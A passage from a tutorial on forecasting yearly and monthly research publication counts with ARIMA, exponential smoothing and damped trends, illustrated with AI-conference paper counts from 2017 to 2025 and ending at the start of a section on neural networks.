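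Combining one round of differencing with one lagged error gives a useful model for noisy monthly counts:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + εₜ + θεₜ₋₁

With θ = −0.6, a count of 20 more papers than forecast raises every later forecast by 8. The model treats 40 percent of the forecast error as lasting and the rest as noise, which makes it equivalent to simple exponential smoothing.

### The full equation

ARIMA(p,d,q) combines p lagged values, d rounds of differencing and q lagged errors:

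wₜ = c + Σφᵢwₜ₋ᵢ + εₜ + Σθⱼεₜ₋ⱼ

The first sum runs from i = 1 to p and the second from j = 1 to q.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| yₜ | Publication count in period t, or its logarithm |
| wₜ | The series after d rounds of differencing |
| c | Constant |
| φᵢ | Weight on the value i periods earlier |
| εₜ | Error in period t, with mean zero and constant variance σ² |
| θⱼ | Weight on the error j periods earlier |
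| B | Backshift operator, which replaces a value by the one before it, so Byₜ = yₜ₋₁ |

Textbooks often write the same model with the backshift operator:

φ(B)(1 − B)ᵈyₜ = c + θ(B)εₜ

Here φ(B) = 1 − φ₁B − … − φₚBᵖ and θ(B) = 1 + θ₁B + … + θ_qB^q. The factor (1 − B)ᵈ differences the series d times, since (1 − B)yₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁.

Over a long horizon, the shape of the forecast depends mainly on d and on whether the model has a constant.

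| Rounds of differencing | Forecast without a constant | Forecast with a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tends to zero | Returns to the mean of the series |
| 1 | Levels off | Approaches a straight line whose slope is the average change |
| 2 | Approaches a straight line whose slope depends on recent values | Follows a quadratic curve |

*Automatic Time Series Forecasting* (Hyndman and Khandakar, 2008) describes a widely used program that chooses ARIMA models automatically. The program allows a constant only with fewer than two rounds of differencing. With two rounds, a constant makes the forecasts follow a quadratic curve, which quickly becomes extreme.

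Monthly counts usually need seasonal terms as well. ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)₁₂ adds P lagged values and Q lagged errors at steps of 12 months, and differences the series D times against the same month a year earlier:

Φ(B¹²)φ(B)(1 − B¹²)ᴰ(1 − B)ᵈyₜ = c + Θ(B¹²)θ(B)εₜ

The capital letters Φ and Θ work like φ and θ, but in steps of a year. Suppose the number of papers rose from 50 in April to 60 in May this year, and from 48 to 55 last year. With d = 1 and D = 1, this May's value becomes (60 − 50) − (55 − 48) = 3, the difference between this year's increase and last year's.

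### Fitting a model

The analyst first decides whether to transform the counts. ARIMA assumes that the errors are about the same size throughout, so logarithms suit a series whose fluctuations grow in proportion to its level. For small counts that follow a Poisson distribution, the fluctuations grow only with the square root of the level, so taking square roots works better.

The analyst next chooses the number of differences. Statistical tests for a unit root, the property that makes a shock permanent, can help. Most, including the common Dickey–Fuller test, start from the hypothesis that a unit root exists. Hyndman and Khandakar think this leads analysts to difference too often, which harms forecasts and widens their prediction intervals. They prefer the KPSS test, which starts from the hypothesis that the series is stationary. If the test rejects stationarity, the analyst differences the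 series and tests again, repeating this until the test no longer rejects it.

The KPSS statistic is ΣSₜ² / (n²s²), where n is the number of values, Sₜ is the running total of deviations from the mean, and s² estimates the variance. The running total stays small if the series keeps crossing its mean, as a stationary series does, but builds up if a trend keeps the series on one side for years. For the six conference counts from 2017 to 2022, the statistic is 0.62, which exceeds the usual 5 percent threshold of 0.46 and suggests differencing. But s² can also allow for correlation between neighbouring years. Including one year of such correlation lowers the statistic to 0.41, and the test no longer rejects stationarity. Six values are too few for the test to be conclusive, so the analyst has to rely on the obvious trend, a more than threefold increase in five years.

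Autocorrelation plots are the traditional way to choose p and q. The autocorrelation function (ACF) gives the correlation between the series and its own values one period earlier, two periods earlier and so on. The partial autocorrelation function (PACF) gives the correlation at each lag after allowing for the shorter lags. Under the standard rule, given in *ARIMA* (Susmel, 2020), a series needs p autoregressive terms if the PACF drops to zero after lag p, and q moving-average terms if the ACF drops to zero after lag q. If both fade gradually, the series needs both kinds of term, and the plots do not show how many of each. According to the textbook chapter, identifying the best model from these plots rarely works.

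An information criterion offers a more general method. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is

AIC = −2 ln L + 2k

where L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model and k is the number of estimated parameters, including the variance of the errors. Lower values are better, so an extra parameter has to improve the fit enough to pay for itself. The corrected version for short series is

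AICc = AIC + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

where n is the number of values left after differencing. In one of Hyndman and Khandakar's examples, with 54 yearly changes in US electricity generation and six parameters, the correction adds only 1.8. It matters far more for the conference series, which has five changes. Adding one autoregressive lag to a model of average change lowers −2 ln L by 3.1. The extra parameter adds 2 to the AIC and 20 to the AICc, so an analyst using the AIC would accept the lag and one using the AICc would reject it.

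These criteria can compare only models with the same number of differences, because differencing changes the data used to compute the likelihood. There are also many candidates to compare, and Hyndman and Khandakar count 480 seasonal models with p and q up to 3 and P and Q up to 1. Their program starts with four simple models, keeps the best, tries models whose orders differ from it by one, and stops when none of these has a lower AIC.

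After estimating the coefficients, the analyst checks the residuals, the model's errors on the training data. They should look like white noise, with no correlation between periods. If each June's residual resembles the previous June's, the model has missed some seasonality. In a short series, residuals can pass the check only because there are too few of them to show a pattern.

### What 10, 20 or 40 yearly counts can support

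The documentation for SAS's *ARIMA Procedure* (2025) calls for at least 30 observations. According to *Fitting models to short time series*, a post on the forecasting blog Hyndsight, that number has no basis in theory or practice, because the requirement depends on the noise and on how many parameters are to be estimated. The post describes a test of automatic ARIMA on 144 series with fewer than 20 observations. The selected models had no parameters for 32 series, one for 95, two for 15 and three for 2.

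Short series support only simple models, as the approximate standard errors in the table show. The table assumes average growth of 29 percent a year, errors of 0.14 on the log scale (about the size of those in the conference series) and a true autoregressive coefficient of 0.5.

| Yearly counts | 95% range for average growth | 95% range for the autoregressive coefficient | Smallest significant autocorrelation |
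|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% to 41% | −0.07 to 1.07 | 0.65 |
| 20 | 21% to 37% | 0.11 to 0.89 | 0.45 |
| 40 | 23% to 35% | 0.23 to 0.77 | 0.31 |

With 10 annual counts, an analyst can roughly estimate the average growth rate but cannot tell whether years of fast growth tend to follow one another. Twenty counts may be enough to estimate one coefficient besides the growth rate, and 40 may be enough for two or three. These figures assume that the same process produced all the data, which becomes less plausible over 40 years of research.

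For monthly counts, differencing with d = 1 and D = 1 removes the first 13 months from the data available for estimation. Hyndman and Kostenko (2007) point out in *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models* that a series with the minimum number of observations may still be too short to estimate the seasonal pattern adequately.

### Forecasting the conference series

Six training counts leave room for little more than ARIMA(0,1,0) plus a constant, the random walk with drift:

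yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + c + εₜ

The estimate of c is the average yearly change, (8,733 − 2,445) / 5 = 1,257.6 papers. The forecast starts from the 2022 count and adds this amount every year. When the model is fitted to the logarithms of the counts, the average change is (9.0749 − 7.8018) / 5 = 0.2546, so the forecast multiplies the count by e^0.2546 ≈ 1.290 every year.

The table also includes the naive forecast and two models with an added autoregressive lag, ARIMA(1,1,0) plus a constant, with coefficients estimated by maximum likelihood. The last column shows the average of the three percentage errors.

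| Forecast from 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 8,733 | 8,733 | 8,733 | 41% |
| Drift, raw counts | 9,991 | 11,248 | 12,506 | 25% |
| Drift and one lag, raw counts | 10,370 | 11,440 | 12,920 | 23% |
| Drift, logarithms | 11,265 | 14,532 | 18,745 | 4% |
| Drift and one lag, logarithms | 10,670 | 13,490 | 17,260 | 10% |
| Actual count | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 | – |

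Taking logarithms of the counts affects the error more here than the choice of ARIMA orders does. It cuts the drift model's average error from 25 to 4 percent, while adding a lag changes the error by 2 percentage points on raw counts and 6 on logarithms.

That comparison depends on how the analyst estimates the lag coefficient. If the analyst instead runs an ordinary regression on the four available pairs of successive log changes, the coefficient rises from 0.35 to 0.48, and the model's long-run growth falls to about 17 percent a year. Its forecast for 2025 is only 13,280 and its average error is 24 percent, so an unnecessary lag can cancel the whole benefit of taking logarithms.

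An analyst at the end of 2022 would also have had little reason to prefer logarithms. Percentage growth had fallen from 48 percent in 2018 to 11 percent in 2022, while the yearly change in the number of papers had fluctuated without a clear trend. The log model did well because growth recovered to 39 percent in 2023, so this one good forecast from one origin does not show that logarithms are generally better. The forecast also depended on the starting year, since the drift uses only the first and last counts. With training data from 2019 onwards, the same model gives about 14,020 papers for 2025, 29 percent too low.

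### Why a model without differencing returns to its mean

With one autoregressive lag and no differencing, the mean of the series is μ = c/(1 − φ), provided that φ lies between −1 and 1. Subtracting μ from both sides of the equation gives

yₜ − μ = φ(yₜ₋₁ − μ) + εₜ

The best forecast of any future error is zero, so each step multiplies the expected gap from the mean by φ. After h steps from the forecast origin T, the forecast is

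ŷ(T+h) = μ + φʰ(y(T) − μ)

Even with a coefficient φ close to 1, the gap between the forecast and the historical mean shrinks toward zero over a long horizon. If φ = 0.95 in a monthly model, the gap halves in about 13.5 months, and only 0.95³⁶ ≈ 0.158 of it remains after 36 months. Suppose a topic has averaged 40 papers a month over its history and has just reached 200. The model forecasts 40 + 0.158 × 160 ≈ 65 papers a month three years later, whereas a random walk without drift would forecast 200.

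A stationary ARIMA model's forecast moves back towards the series mean, which is a serious bias for an emerging technology. The mean includes the early months when hardly anyone worked on the topic, so the forecast returns towards a level the field has already left. This also applies to ARIMA(1,0,1), the model in Glavackij and colleagues' arXiv test. Its moving-average term changes only the first forecast step, after which the gap between the forecast and the mean shrinks as it would without the term. A stationary model makes more sense for an established topic whose share has fluctuated around one level for decades, as RNA's has in PubMed.

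### How prediction intervals widen

A prediction interval is a range that should contain the actual count with a stated probability, often 95 percent. For a random walk fitted to annual counts, the error in a forecast h years ahead is the sum of h separate yearly errors. If each has variance σ², the sum has variance hσ². The width of the interval is therefore proportional to √h, and a forecast four years ahead has an interval twice as wide as a forecast for next year.

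In a stationary model, old errors fade, and the variance after h periods is

σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²)

In a stationary AR(1) model, the standard deviation of the forecast error approaches a limit. With φ = 0.95, it never exceeds 3.2σ, while for a random walk it reaches 6σ after 36 months and keeps growing. A stationary model can therefore forecast a decline for a growing topic and give that forecast a misleadingly narrow range.

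For the conference data on the log scale, σ is about 0.138. If the drift were known exactly, the 95 percent interval would run from about 8,600 to 14,760 papers for 2023 and from 11,740 to 29,920 for 2025. But the drift is estimated from only five changes, which raises the variance from hσ² to σ²(h + h²/5) and widens the 2025 interval to between 10,370 and 33,870. The log model's central forecast turned out well, but its 2025 interval includes both slow growth and a near-quadrupling.

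The raw-count model gives a far narrower interval for 2025, about 10,800 to 14,220 after the same allowance. All three actual counts lie above its intervals. The textbook chapter *Forecasting* explains that ARIMA intervals tend to be too narrow because they usually account only for variation in the errors, not for uncertainty about the coefficients or the choice of orders. They also assume that past patterns will continue.

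### Small counts and outside predictors

Ordinary ARIMA treats errors as normally distributed, which can produce impossible forecasts when counts are small. If the number of papers has a mean and variance of 3.3, a normal 95 percent interval runs from −0.3 to 6.9.

Poisson autoregression avoids this by forecasting the parameter of a Poisson distribution. A common version is

λₜ = ω + αyₜ₋₁ + βλₜ₋₁

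where λₜ is the expected count and ω, α and β are coefficients that cannot be negative. With ω = 0.5 and α = β = 0.4, an expected count of 2 and an actual count of 5 in the latest month give an expected count of 0.5 + 2 + 0.8 = 3.3 for the next. The chance of seeing no papers at all is e^(−3.3), or 3.7 percent.

A Poisson distribution has a variance equal to its mean, but papers often arrive in clusters, for example when a journal publishes a special issue. Negative binomial autoregression allows for this with a variance of λ + λ²/r, where a smaller r means more clustering. With r = 2, the chance of no papers next month rises to 14 percent, although the expected count is still 3.3.

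With either distribution, the expected count reverts to a mean of ω/(1 − α − β) when α + β is below 1. In this example, the mean is 2.5. To model a growing topic, the analyst therefore has to add a trend or another source of growth to the equation.

An outside predictor is one such source. In a regression with ARIMA errors,

yₜ = βxₜ + nₜ

xₜ is the predictor, β is its effect and nₜ follows an ARIMA model. If xₜ is research funding in the same year, the analyst has to forecast funding before forecasting papers. Funding from two years earlier avoids this for horizons of up to two years. Tsai and colleagues review a study of space exploration by Howell and others (2021) in which ARIMA with outside predictors forecast spacecraft lifespans better than ARIMA alone. That is a measure of performance, however, and does not show that outside predictors improve forecasts of publication counts.

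A vector autoregression forecasts several series from one another's past values. Chen and Wang (2026) explain in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* that p series with L lags require p²L autoregressive coefficients. Modelling the five AI conferences as separate series with two lags would take 50 coefficients, but there are at most 30 counts from 2017 to 2022. An analyst would need to restrict the coefficients heavily or use fewer series.

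### Uses on research topics

Yue, Liu and Hu (2020), in *Evolution Analysis of Hot Topics with Trend-Prediction*, applied ARIMA to stem cell research in the United States. They used a topic model to extract topics from the papers and measured each topic's strength every year from 2000 to 2018. They picked out five hot topics, including cancer stem cells and blood stem cell transplantation, using average strengths and fitted straight lines. They then forecast the topics' strength with ARIMA and predicted their content with Word2Vec, which represents words as vectors according to the contexts in which they appear. They acknowledge that interpreting content from single words can be ambiguous.

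Yue and colleagues' choice of orders is open to question. They compared 24 models by BIC, which is similar to the AIC but has a penalty for extra parameters that depends on the length of the series. ARIMA(2,0,1) had the lowest value, −140.00, barely below −139.63 for the simpler ARIMA(1,0,1). The best model with one difference, ARIMA(1,1,0), had −136.13, but BIC values are not comparable between models with different numbers of differences. The 24 candidates also omit ARIMA(0,1,0), the random walk that any more complex model should beat. Because ARIMA(2,0,1) has no differencing, its forecasts return to the historical mean, an odd assumption for topics selected partly for their trends.

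Bildosola Agirregomezkorta, González Casimiro and Moral Zuazo (2017), in *An approach for modelling and forecasting research activity related to an emerging technology*, present a five-step method for forecasting research activity from bibliographic records, using text mining and time-series models. They used structural time series models, which are related to ARIMA and describe a series through unobserved components such as a changing level and slope. They applied the method to cloud computing, with one series for each of five sub-technologies. Privacy and security had been the most active, and they expected interest in it to hold steady in the near future.

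In a related study of big data, *Technology Roadmapping of Emerging Technologies*, Bildosola, Río-Bélver and colleagues (2018) collected 5,334 records on the basic technology and 5,991 on its applications, covering 2012 to 2016. They grouped terms that often appear together into sub-technologies, then added up the frequencies of those terms each month. If a sub-technology's three terms appeared 2, 4 and 3 times, its value for that month was 9. This counts uses of the terms rather than papers, since one paper can contain all three. They forecast by fitting a straight line to the last three years. A fitted line treats a recent departure from the trend as temporary, whereas a random walk with drift starts its forecast from the latest value.

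Long-established fields provide more data for fitting ARIMA models. Tsai and colleagues describe a study by You and others (2017) that fitted models to 372 months of patents on coherent light generators (lasers) and tested them on the next 93 months. ARIMA(0,1,1) was best for monthly counts and ARIMA(0,2,3) for cumulative counts. The extra difference is expected, because differencing a cumulative count once gives the monthly count. For publications, Tsai and colleagues cite Gui and Xu (2021), who trained models on yearly counts of robotics papers in eight research areas from 1996 to 2016. ARIMA had larger errors than a hybrid neural network, but the test covered only three years.

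### Turning points, surges and short histories

ARIMA models extrapolate relationships that held in the training data, so they cannot predict a change whose cause lies outside the series. The five AI conferences had fewer than 340 papers a year with the phrase "language model" up to 2022, then 944 in 2023. Even if the count had climbed from zero in 2017 to 340 in 2022, a random walk with drift on raw counts would have forecast only 408 for 2023. A model with differencing starts from the new level once the surge appears in the data, but that is too late for early warning.

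Turning points cause errors in the other direction. Papers on diffusion models rose from 128 in 2022 to 1,696 in 2024. The log transformation worked well for the conference total, but here a log model with drift, fitted to those three years, would have forecast 6,170 papers for 2025, almost three times the actual 2,101. The same model fitted to raw counts would have forecast 2,480, an error of 18 percent.

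Analysts can allow for structural breaks by letting the coefficients change at dates that change-point methods estimate from the data. Chen and Wang note that these methods depend on the size of the break and how much information each segment contains. Soon after a technology takes off, the new segment may contain only one or two yearly counts.

For a technology in its first years, the choice of model can affect the forecast more than anything in the data. Papers on retrieval-augmented generation numbered 1, 22 and 97 in three successive years. A random walk with drift forecasts 145 papers for the following year when fitted to the raw counts and about 955 when fitted to their logarithms. Three counts are too few to tell which forecast is more plausible.

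## Exponential smoothing

Exponential smoothing gives more weight to recent counts when it updates its estimates of level, trend and seasonality. A random walk with drift, by contrast, gives every past change the same weight, so growth in 2018 affects the forecast as much as growth in 2022.

### Simple smoothing

Simple exponential smoothing tracks only the level. The new level is a weighted average of the latest count and the old level:

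ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)ℓₜ₋₁

Here ℓₜ is the level after period t, yₜ is the count, and α is a smoothing parameter between 0 and 1. The forecast for every future period is the latest level. If the old level is 50, the new count is 60 and α = 0.4, the new level is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54.

The old level is itself an average of earlier counts. Substituting its formula repeatedly gives

ℓₜ = αyₜ + α(1 − α)yₜ₋₁ + α(1 − α)²yₜ₋₂ + …

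With α = 0.4, the weights on the last five counts, from newest to oldest, are 0.4, 0.24, 0.144, 0.086 and 0.052, which add up to 92 percent of the total. A larger α puts more weight on recent counts. The last two counts account for 96 percent of the weight when α = 0.8, but only 36 percent when α = 0.2.

Simple smoothing lags behind a growing series. If a topic gains 5 papers every month and α = 0.4, the forecast for the next month settles at 5 / 0.4 = 12.5 papers too low. Raising α reduces the lag, but even with α = 1 the method only repeats the latest count, which is the naive forecast.

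### Holt's trend

Holt's method, named after the economist Charles Holt, adds a running estimate of the trend, bₜ:

ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β\*(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β\*)bₜ₋₁

The method first extends the old level by the old trend, then averages the result with the new count. The change in level then updates the trend, at a speed that depends on a second smoothing parameter, β\*. The forecast h periods ahead is a straight line:

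ŷ(t+h) = ℓₜ + hbₜ

Suppose the level is 100, the trend is 5 papers a month, α = 0.4 and β\* = 0.2. The forecast for next month is 105. If 115 papers appear, the level becomes 0.4 × 115 + 0.6 × 105 = 109, and the trend becomes 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.8. The forecast for three months later is 109 + 3 × 5.8 = 126.4.

### The damped trend

Growth rarely continues at the same rate for long, and a straight line becomes less plausible the further it extends. A damped trend shrinks by a factor φ, between 0 and 1, with each period:

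ℓₜ = αyₜ + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + φbₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β\*(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β\*)φbₜ₋₁

ŷ(t+h) = ℓₜ + (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)bₜ

When the damping factor φ is 1, the damped trend method is the same as Holt's method. When φ is smaller, Hyndman writes in *Forecasting in R*, short-run forecasts have a trend and long-run forecasts are constant. The forecasts approach ℓₜ + bₜφ/(1 − φ). For example, with a level of 109, a trend of 5.8 and a φ of 0.9, the forecast is 123.1 three months ahead and approaches 161.2 in the long run. Analysts usually keep φ between about 0.8 and 0.98, because smaller values remove the trend almost at once and larger ones hardly change it.

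### Holt-Winters seasonality

For monthly counts, the Holt-Winters method adds a seasonal term for each month. In the additive version, sₜ is the number of papers by which a month usually exceeds or falls short of the level, and m is the number of periods in a year:

ℓₜ = α(yₜ − sₜ₋ₘ) + (1 − α)(ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)

bₜ = β\*(ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁) + (1 − β\*)bₜ₋₁

sₜ = γ(yₜ − ℓₜ₋₁ − bₜ₋₁) + (1 − γ)sₜ₋ₘ

The forecast for h months ahead is ℓₜ + hbₜ plus the latest seasonal term s for that month. The multiplicative version multiplies and divides by s instead of adding and subtracting it, which suits a growing topic whose May peak grows with it.

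Suppose the level is 50, the trend is 2 and May usually has 1.2 times as many papers as an average month. The forecast for May is (50 + 2) × 1.2 = 62.4. If 75 papers appear, the method divides by 1.2 to get a seasonally adjusted count of 62.5. With α = 0.3, the level rises to 0.3 × 62.5 + 0.7 × 52 = 55.15. With γ = 0.2, the factor for the following May becomes 0.2 × 75/52 + 0.8 × 1.2 = 1.25. The method treats part of the excess over the forecast as growth, part as a stronger May peak and the rest as noise.

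Monthly Holt-Winters requires estimating 16 numbers: three smoothing parameters, a starting level, a starting trend and 11 independent seasonal terms. Sixteen months of data are therefore barely enough to fit the model and leave none for checking its accuracy.

### From recipes to statistical models

The equations so far produce a single number for each future period, with no range around it. The error, trend and seasonal (ETS) framework turns them into statistical models by adding a random error. Holt's method becomes

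yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + εₜ

ℓₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁ + αεₜ

bₜ = bₜ₋₁ + βεₜ

where β = αβ\*. These equations give the same forecasts as before. In the earlier example the error was 115 − 105 = 10, so the level rises to 105 + 0.4 × 10 = 109 and the trend to 5 + 0.08 × 10 = 5.8.

Three letters identify each model, for its error, trend and seasonality. A stands for additive, M for multiplicative, N for none and Aᵈ for an additive damped trend. Simple smoothing with additive errors is ETS(A,N,N), Holt's method is ETS(A,A,N) and its damped version is ETS(A,Aᵈ,N). With multiplicative errors, the first equation becomes

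yₜ = (ℓₜ₋₁ + bₜ₋₁)(1 + εₜ)

so the size of a typical error grows with the forecast. If ε has a standard deviation of 0.14, the typical error is 14 papers on a forecast of 100 and 140 on a forecast of 1,000. Multiplicative models need counts above zero, which can rule them out for a technology's first months.

Once the analyst assumes a probability distribution for the errors, software can search for the parameters and starting values that maximise the likelihood of the observed counts. With additive, normally distributed errors, this is the same as minimising the sum of squared one-step errors. The likelihood also gives an AICc for comparing a damped trend with an undamped one, but six yearly counts are too few for this comparison. Holt's method has five quantities to estimate (α, β, the starting level, the starting trend and the error variance). With n = 6 and k = 5, the AICc correction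 divides by n − k − 1 = 0, so the AICc is undefined. An analyst at the end of 2022 could not have used it to decide whether to damp the conference series.

The model also gives prediction intervals. For simple smoothing with additive errors, the variance of the forecast error h periods ahead is σ²[1 + (h − 1)α²]. For Holt's method it is

σ²[1 + Σ(α + jβ)²]

where the sum runs from j = 1 to h − 1. With α = 0.4, β = 0.08 and a one-month standard deviation of 10 papers, the standard deviation after 12 months is about 17 papers for simple smoothing and 32 for Holt's method. Uncertainty about the trend accounts for the difference, because an error in the trend adds to the forecast error every month.

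### The conference series with a damped trend

To isolate the effect of damping on the running example, take the logarithm of the 2022 count as the final level and the average yearly log growth from 2017 to 2022, about 0.255, as the final trend. Without damping, this gives the same forecasts as the random walk with drift. With φ = 0.9, the sum φ + φ² + φ³ is 2.439, so the forecast for 2025 is

8,733 × e^(2.439 × 0.2546) ≈ 16,250

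| Damping factor | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 11,265 | 14,532 | 18,745 | 4% |
| 0.98 | 11,208 | 14,313 | 18,189 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 10,982 | 13,497 | 16,250 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 10,706 | 12,601 | 14,355 | 17% |
| Actual count | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 | – |

Damping failed here because growth sped up. The number of papers grew by an average of 29.0 percent a year up to 2022, then by 31.4 percent a year up to 2025. Any φ below 1 lowers the forecast, and matching the 2025 count would have required a φ of about 1.035, which makes the trend accelerate forever. Khanbayov and Kurban consider the faster growth consistent with rising investment in AI, a larger research community and easier publishing. They did not test these causes, none of which was visible in the six training counts.

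Damping was still a reasonable choice in 2022, when growth had just fallen to 11 percent. An analyst who gave recent years more weight, as exponential smoothing normally does, would have forecast less accurately than the results in the table. If the final trend is set to the latest year's log growth alone, 0.103, the forecast for 2025 is about 11,910 papers even without damping.

Damping helps when growth is slowing. In a lecture on exponential smoothing, Grabocka shows that linear and exponential trends overshoot the number of air passengers and that a damped trend overshoots less. The textbook section *7.2 Trend methods* compares one-year forecasts of the number of sheep in Asia, using data from 1970 to 2007. The mean absolute error was 8.0 million sheep with a damped trend, 8.5 million with simple smoothing and 8.8 million with Holt's method.

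Growth in papers on diffusion models slowed much more abruptly. The log drift model fitted to 2022–2024 forecast 6,170 papers for 2025, and a damping factor of 0.9 lowers this to about 5,430, still far above the actual 2,101. On raw counts, the same factor lowers the forecast from 2,480 to about 2,400. Ordinary damping reduces growth gradually, so it corrects little of the error when a topic's growth nearly stops within a year.

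Damping matters more at long horizons. Extending the conference series from 2025 at its average growth rate gives 73,000 papers in 2030, while damping the same trend with φ = 0.9 gives about 51,900. The damped forecast is still 2.6 times the 2025 total, because damping a trend in logarithms reduces the percentage growth rate only gradually.

### The overlap with ARIMA

Some smoothing methods and ARIMA models are the same model in different notation. In simple smoothing, yₜ = ℓₜ₋₁ + εₜ and the level changes by αεₜ₋₁ between one forecast and the next. Subtracting the equation for yₜ₋₁ from the one for yₜ therefore gives

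yₜ − yₜ₋₁ = εₜ − (1 − α)εₜ₋₁

Simple exponential smoothing is ARIMA(0,1,1) with θ = α − 1, so the earlier ARIMA example with θ = −0.6 is simple smoothing with α = 0.4. OTexts' *8.10 ARIMA vs ETS* lists the ARIMA equivalents of exponential smoothing models, which apply when the errors are additive.

| Smoothing method | ARIMA model | Coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | ARIMA(0,1,1) | θ₁ = α − 1 |
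| Holt | ARIMA(0,2,2) | θ₁ = α + β − 2, θ₂ = 1 − α |
| Damped trend | ARIMA(1,1,2) | φ₁ = φ, θ₁ = α + φβ − 1 − φ, θ₂ = (1 − α)φ |

Double exponential smoothing, a variant of Holt's method that uses one parameter for both level and trend, is also an ARIMA(0,2,2) model. SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* gives the model's moving-average part as (1 − θB)² with θ = 1 − α, so the smoothing parameter α determines both moving-average coefficients.

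ETS models with multiplicative errors, trends or seasonality have no ARIMA equivalent, and many ARIMA models have no ETS equivalent. According to OTexts, all ETS models are non-stationary, whereas some ARIMA models are stationary. Forecasts from ARIMA(1,0,1) therefore return towards a growing topic's historical mean, but those from simple exponential smoothing do not. Analysts should compare ETS and ARIMA models by their forecasts of later counts, because software calculates the two families' likelihoods differently, which makes their AIC values incomparable.

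### Tests on research topics

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting Developments of Core Topics in Science and Technology with Trend Analysis*, compared exponential smoothing with ARIMA on literature about underwater sensing and information technology. They grouped the literature into topics, picked out the core ones with a strategic diagram, which places topics on two axes, and forecast how strongly each would trend. Exponential smoothing had a smaller mean absolute error and average RMSE than ARIMA. Cui and colleagues add that the choice of initial parameters and the number of published papers affect forecast accuracy.

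The overlap between the families makes this result hard to interpret. If the smoothing method was simple or Holt's, an ARIMA search that included ARIMA(0,1,1) and ARIMA(0,2,2) could have chosen the same model. A better score for smoothing may then reflect how the analysts chose the ARIMA orders more than the accuracy of ARIMA itself. A lower average error also doesn't show that smoothing was more accurate on most topics, since a few large errors could have raised ARIMA's average. The study also forecast a topic's "trending degree" within one field, not its publication count.

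Other tests found no consistently best method. Smith and Agrawal (2015), as described by Tsai and colleagues, forecast patents in three areas of data processing, holding back the last 15 months of data. Both Holt-Winters and ARIMA gave acceptable forecasts, but neither was best on every series. Widodo and others (2011) used PubMed publications from 1965 to 2010 and found that regression and other machine-learning methods could beat both Holt's method and Holt-Winters if the analyst initialised their parameters well.

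### Starting values

Exponential smoothing updates an earlier estimate, so it needs a starting level and trend. Their influence fades as the series gets longer. In simple smoothing with α = 0.2, the starting level still has 26 percent of the weight after six counts but less than 1 percent after 24.

A common choice is to start the level at the first count and the trend at the first change. The conference series shows how much the starting trend can matter. The table gives the results of Holt's method on the logarithms of the six training counts, with α = 0.8 and β\* = 0.2. Only the starting trend differs.

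| Starting trend | Growth at the start | Growth at the end of 2022 | Forecast for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First yearly change | 48% a year | 33% a year | 21,580 |
| Average yearly change | 29% a year | 27% a year | 18,580 |
| Zero | 0% a year | 17% a year | 14,040 |

The forecasts range from 29 percent below the actual count to 9 percent above it. After six counts, about a third of the starting trend remains in the final trend, but only about 1 percent would remain after 20 counts with the same parameters.

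Estimating the starting values by maximum likelihood avoids an arbitrary choice, but it adds two more parameters to estimate from a series with hardly enough data for one. Programs also differ in their defaults. Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Double Exponential Smoothing* describes separate procedures for when the software finds the smoothing parameters and for when the analyst sets them. *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework* (2026) warns that different implementations or parameters can materially change forecasts from the same data, and recommends that analysts document their settings and software versions. For a series of six or ten counts, analysts should also try several plausible starting values and report the range of forecasts.

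### Sudden surges

Exponential smoothing spreads its response to new data over several periods, so its forecasts lag when growth changes suddenly. Suppose the smoothed level for papers with the phrase "language model" had reached 340 by the end of 2022. With α = 0.5, the 944 papers from 2023 would raise the level only to 642, and simple smoothing would forecast 642 papers for every later year, far below the 3,720 counted in 2025.

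A trend term improves a forecast only if future growth resembles past growth. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) counts the papers that went through review at ICLR, one of the five AI conferences. The number rose from 4,833 for the 2023 conference to 11,423 for 2025, 18,791 for 2026 and 40,458 for 2027. Constant growth fitted to 2023–2025 gives about 26,400 papers for 2027, 35 percent too low. Starting from the 2025 count and damping the same growth rate by 0.9 gives about 23,800. Even starting from the 2026 count and repeating that year's 65 percent growth gives only 30,900.

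If faster growth lasts, the trend estimated by Holt's method eventually approaches the new rate. *KnowMe Paper Radar* (2026) estimates that computer-science submissions to arXiv grew by 9.5 percent a year in 2020–2022 and 25.2 percent a year in 2023–2025. The increase is much smaller when measured against the 2010–2022 average of 22.7 percent. If growth in a monthly series jumped from 9.5 to 25.2 percent a year, Holt's method applied to logarithms with α = 1 and β\* = 0.05 would estimate a trend of 16.5 percent a year after 12 months and 20.4 percent after 24.

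A larger β\* would close the gap faster, but it would also make the forecast more sensitive to noise. With α = 1, a single month 10 percent above a flat series produces a forecast of 77 percent growth a year if β\* = 0.5, and 6 percent if β\* = 0.05.

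## Neural networks trained on past counts

With exponential smoothing, the forecast is set in advance to be a level plus a trend. A neural network has no such fixed form, so it could learn, for instance, that a topic grows quickly while small and slowly once large. But a single technology provides very few examples to learn from.

### Turning a series into examples

The analyst makes training examples by sliding a window along the series one period at a time. At each position, the counts inside the window are the inputs, and the next count is the target the network should learn to predict. With a three-year window, the nine conference counts that Khanbayov and Kurban compiled yield six examples.

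| Inputs | Target | Year of target |
|---|---|---|
| 2,445; 3,614; 5,438 | 6,389 | 2020 |
| 3,614; 5,438; 6,389 | 7,875 | 2021 |
| 5,438; 6,389; 7,875 | 8,733 | 2022 |
| 6,389; 7,875; 8,733 | 12,121 | 2023 |
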